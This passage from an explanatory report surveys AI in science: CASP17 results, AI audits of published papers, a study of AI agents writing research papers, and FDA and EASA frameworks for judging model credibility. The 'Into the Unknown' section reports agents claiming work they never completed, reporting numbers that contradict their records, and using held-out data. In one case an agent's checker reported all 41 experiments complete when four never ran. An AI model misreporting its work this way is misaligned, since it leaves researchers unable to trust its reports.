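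They therefore concentrated the 2026 round, CASP17, on the weak spots, including immune complexes, drug-like molecules and proteins with few known relatives. The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. According to the Xinhua article *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among the structures they produce. The article gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether the best methods now predict most immune complexes correctly.

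Even in a well-run blind contest such as CASP, the targets are not a random sample of the proteins people want predictions for, because they include only proteins that someone chose to study and managed to measure. Disordered regions have no single structure to compare a prediction against. A target can also resemble a protein in the training data, so CASP's organisers look for targets without known relatives.

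Blind tests also take a lot of work and money. CASP depends on laboratories that share their unpublished work and on assessors who spend months on the analysis. A forum post by boboviz (2025), relaying a report in STAT, said that Google DeepMind, whose models CASP evaluates, would make a one-time gift to keep the contest going for about 12 months. The prospective docking study needed several hundred newly made molecules for just two receptors. For the Galactic Centre or a black hole's spin, nobody has an answer that could be withheld for a blind test.

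### AI as a checker of papers

In November 2026, Casey Handmer published an audit that used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 "major errors" in astrophysics. The audit covered about 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of them received only a shallow screening for warning signs such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text. The 872 errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers.

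Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the alleged errors. The first concerned a 2015 study of how galaxies' chemical composition changes over time. The alleged error was that the study's simulations agreed with observations only if one mixed different ways of calibrating the observations. Torrey thought the study's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and that the AI's correction relied too heavily on one calibration that researchers generally avoid using alone. Torrey had co-written a paper that criticised the study's claim, so he had no obvious motive to defend the study.

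Durrett concluded that many of the 872 errors were the AI's own mistakes. A handful of examples can't show what share of the 872 are false, because Torrey chose papers that were already familiar. Still, an average of 1.3 major errors per closely checked paper suggests that the audit counted many debatable judgements as errors.

Checks in mathematics have produced lower figures. Tim Gehrunger's *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports on an AI search for counterexamples to the statements in 793 preprints. About 6% of the 656 preprints posted before August 2026 had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. Of the 137 posted in August and September, two had one, or about 1.5%. The decline might mean that more mathematicians now check their drafts with AI before posting them, but two papers are too few to be sure.

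*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a smaller trial in which AI checked a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and the mistakes in all five were real. Mathematics suits this kind of checking because a person can verify a counterexample directly, whereas deciding if a simulation agrees well enough with observations takes judgement.

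The tools are also improving quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured the share of errors that AI checkers find in papers that evaluate government policies. On a test set with one error per paper, that share rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with the best model in July 2026. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

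Even with a high detection rate, false alarms can outnumber real finds when errors are rare, as with the lists of candidate materials. An expert still has to check every flagged paper before anyone publishes the list as a list of errors.

### AI as an author

AI also writes papers, and readers may not know when it has. The blogger and journal editor telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, discusses an estimate that more than half of recent astronomy preprints had help from a language model, while only a tiny fraction declared it. The estimate compares how often certain words appear with a model of how often they would have appeared without AI, so errors in that model would affect the result. Help with writing is very different from AI-generated research, but if so few authors disclose writing help, a checklist that relies on disclosure may miss more serious uses.

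Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested whether AI agents can do the research itself. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and set the conditions a good study would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with the original code and data, internet access and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check.

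| Integrity problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |

The last problem is leakage, and the agents committed it even though their instructions stated all the conditions in advance.

A paper failed if it violated any single integrity condition, so the 114 failing papers include some with only minor defects. If papers had needed to meet only 90% of the conditions, 104 would still have failed. Among the agents, GPT-6 Astra passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none.

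The grader was an AI, GPT-6 Astra, which also received the best marks. Lee and colleagues had it grade each paper four times and combined the verdicts, which reduces random variation but not any consistent preference for its own work. They also inspected the working records of 64 papers by hand. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted weak checks as proof that its work was complete or satisfactory.

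In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, using a list copied from the faulty schedule. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four of the planned experiments had never started.

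## Evidence required before engineering and medical use

Most research checklists are voluntary, but a regulator can reject a model's output until the developer shows that it is reliable enough for the decision at hand. Long before learned models became common, engineers developed verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) to judge whether computer simulations were reliable enough to use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has borrowed from VVUQ in a draft framework for AI.

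### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

*How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) explains verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that those equations represent the real system well enough for the intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how much the answer could vary because researchers don't know the inputs exactly.

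Suppose engineers simulate how a bridge bends. To verify the software, they run it on a simple beam whose exact solution they know. With many common methods, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to about a quarter. To validate the model, they put a load on a real bridge and compare the measured bending with the prediction. To quantify the uncertainty, they repeat the simulation with different plausible values for the steel's stiffness.

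Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, and colleagues analysed the uncertainty in CovidSim, the epidemic simulation that helped persuade the British government to impose lockdowns in 2020. They focused on 60 of its 940 parameters and found that 19 dominated the predictions. Just three, including the effectiveness of social distancing, accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. In one scenario, the average death toll across all their runs was almost double that of the single run in the CovidSim modellers' best-known report.

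Validation also applies to learned models, and it matters even more for them than for equation-based models because they have no equations that would justify trusting them outside their training data. Verification applies only in part. Developers can check their code for mistakes, but a trained network has no exact solution that it should approach as the calculation gets finer. Its behaviour comes from the training data, so developers have to check that too.

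Uncertainty quantification is the hardest part to transfer to machine-learned models. Epidemiologists can give a plausible range for the time before an infected person becomes infectious, but nobody can do that for one of a network's million weights, because the weights have no physical meaning. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) states that good modelling practice has lagged behind the spread of learned models in science.

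### The FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply to the docking studies described earlier. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's context of use.
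3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The context of use is the model's specific role in answering the question, including whether other evidence will be considered alongside it. Model risk combines model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The same model can therefore pose different risks in different uses. A force field that often gets migration barriers wrong might be acceptable for choosing which battery materials to test, but not for setting a battery's maximum charging speed.

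In one of the FDA's examples, an imaginary Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The developer now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other baseline data, so that low-risk participants can go home. Model influence is high in this context of use because the model alone decides who can safely leave. The decision consequence is also high, because someone could have the reaction far from treatment, so the overall model risk is high.

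The FDA ends the example there, explaining that the right evidence depends on the details of each drug programme. But its general list for step 4 shows what the developer might have to provide. The developer would describe the training data, explain who labelled them and how, and test the model on independent data, for example from a different clinical trial. Even data from another trial can share a flaw with the training data. The developer would also have to explain why the test participants resemble those in the new study, and give a confidence interval for every measure of performance.

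Continuing the example with invented numbers, suppose 60 participants in the test data had the reaction, and the model rated all 60 as high-risk. Even a model that misses 5% of such people would do the same about one time in 20. If 40 people in the new study will have the reaction, a 5% miss rate would mean sending two of them home.

In step 7, the developer or the FDA might decide that this evidence is too weak. The developer could then collect more data, change the model, add safeguards or give up the proposed use. The developer could also require a blood test before anyone goes home, which would reduce the model's influence. But the decision consequence would stay high, because the FDA defines it without regard to how the model is used.

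The agency's other example shows the effect of such a check. A manufacturer uses a camera system to assess the fill volume of every vial of Drug B, and also measures a sample of vials from each batch. An incorrect volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. The FDA considers the model's influence low because of the sampling, so the overall model risk is medium.

That rating seems generous if the model's errors are rare. Suppose 50 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the camera system misses them all. A random sample of 50 vials would reveal a widespread fault, but it would include at least one of these underfilled vials only about 22% of the time.

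The guidance does not appear to have become final. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called it a draft in June 2026, as did the FDA's entry in the government's guidance register in July. In November, the FDA (2026) described a regulatory framework for AI as "a key priority". (The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", under a presidential order.) Even a final version would not be binding, and companies could use another approach that complied with the law.

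### Engineering standards and aviation

The FDA based the first three steps on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for physics-based models of medical devices. Those steps transfer easily to machine-learned models because the harm from a wrong decision doesn't depend on the kind of model that caused it. The evidence in step 4 varies with the kind of model, and the FDA did not take that part from the standard. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* page lists a separate committee for machine learning.

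The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA plans to later add generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed new version of its more general AI guidance.

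In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) says that the evidence should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. These two factors are close to the FDA's decision consequence and model influence. But EASA is stricter than the FDA about independent checks. An AI tool may avoid formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Measuring a sample of Drug B's vials would not meet that condition, because most of the camera's readings would go unchecked.

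EASA also expects developers to declare the conditions in which a system works, known as its operational domain. A system that recognises runways, for example, might be approved only for daylight. Once the system enters service, EASA expects developers to watch for declining performance. The FDA usually assesses a model's output at a single point in time, but it also recommends continued monitoring when a model stays in use, as in drug manufacturing.

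### Estimating uncertainty from a network's weights

The FDA wants developers to explain how they estimated the uncertainty of a model's predictions, but it doesn't prescribe a method. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) proposes one for neural networks. Many slightly different sets of weights would fit the training data about as well as the trained weights do. If those alternatives give very different predictions for a new case, the model's prediction for that case is uncertain.

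A network with a million weights has far too many alternatives to try. Edeling and Coveney therefore look for a few directions, each a particular combination of changes to the weights, along which the training error curves upwards most sharply. They change the weights by random amounts along these directions, with

variance of the change = 1 / (βλ + 1/s²)

where λ is the curvature of the error in that direction, s² is the variance they would allow without any data, and β sets how strongly the data count. The sharper the curvature, the smaller the changes.

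One method runs the network with 1,000 altered sets of weights and, for each case, takes a range that contains 90% of the predictions. It first alters the weights along one direction, then adds more directions until these ranges contain at least 90% of the true values in a calibration set kept out of training.

In a standard Bayesian analysis, β is proportional to the number of training records. With 20 times as much data, the variance in a well-constrained direction falls to about a twentieth. Edeling and Coveney leave the number of records out of β, so the variance doesn't shrink just because the dataset grows. They found that their version needed far fewer directions:

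| Test | Weights | Directions needed, new version | Directions needed, standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve, 50 training points | 2,701 | 2 | 31 |
| Artificial curve, 1,000 training points | 2,701 | 2 | 43 |
| Strength of concrete, 1,030 records | about 1 million | 3 | more than 50 |

On the concrete data, the standard version's ranges contained only about 60% of the true values even with 50 directions. But the comparison may be unfair to the standard version, because the ranges reflect only differences between sets of weights, while the measured strengths also contain noise. A standard analysis would normally add that noise separately, which would widen its ranges.

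The 90% coverage on concrete is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Edeling and Coveney used the same set of about 103 records to choose the number of directions and to measure the coverage. They did not test the finished method on separate records.

Edeling and Coveney's third test used a network with about 1.6 million weights that generates molecules as strings of characters. Normally, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were valid. With the new version, the number fell to 6,863 for one direction and 4,435 for three. They describe the test as a study of how sensitive the generator is to changes in its weights. They had not expected better predictions, because the generator was already reasonably well calibrated.

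The method covers only one source of error. *Uncertainty quantification for deep learning*, by van Leeuwen, Chiu and Yang, also lists the input data, the training and test data, and imperfections in the model. For example, the method would miss an instrument error shared by the training and calibration data. It also explores only weights close to one trained solution, but retraining the network might produce a quite different one. Highfield, who has written with Coveney, notes that nobody has yet shown the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

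### Vague requirements and the cost of evidence

Developers can object that requirements like the FDA's are vague. *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025), by the law firm Covington, says drug companies had received "limited direction" on what the agency expected of AI models before it issued its draft guidance. The draft lists the questions to answer but doesn't define what counts as a sufficient answer, and both its examples stop before the most expensive steps.

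The FDA's solution is for companies to discuss their plans with it early. That can settle what one company has to do, but it doesn't help others unless the agency publishes its decision. Staff changes may also delay clearer rules. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have left, and that some people worry about the effect on guidance.

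The other objection is cost, which rises steeply as the acceptable error rate falls. The table shows roughly how much test data the developer would need for Drug A to rule out a given miss rate with 95% confidence, assuming 4% of participants have the reaction and the model misses none of them.

| Miss rate to rule out | People with the reaction | Total participants |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 1,500 |
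| 1% | 300 | 7,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 75,000 |

Few developers could afford a trial with 75,000 participants. If regulators required evidence that strong for every model, they would block many uses in which a mistake does little harm, such as choosing which compounds to test next. But accepting the weakest evidence for every model would put Drug A's participants at risk.

This is the main argument for scaling the evidence to the consequences. The FDA says it may ask for very little information about some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may ask for everything on its list and possibly more. EASA similarly wants to allow "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas, as Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). A developer that can't afford the evidence for a high-risk use can often reduce the model's influence instead. With Drug A, a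 blood test for everyone would reduce the savings from sending people home, but would probably cost far less than a trial of 75,000 people.

Scaling the required evidence to risk works only if the risk rating is right. The developer usually proposes the rating and benefits if it is low, so the FDA has good reason to review it before testing starts. A rating also applies to only one context of use, but a model's output can end up in others, as happened with the enzyme model DeepECtransformer.
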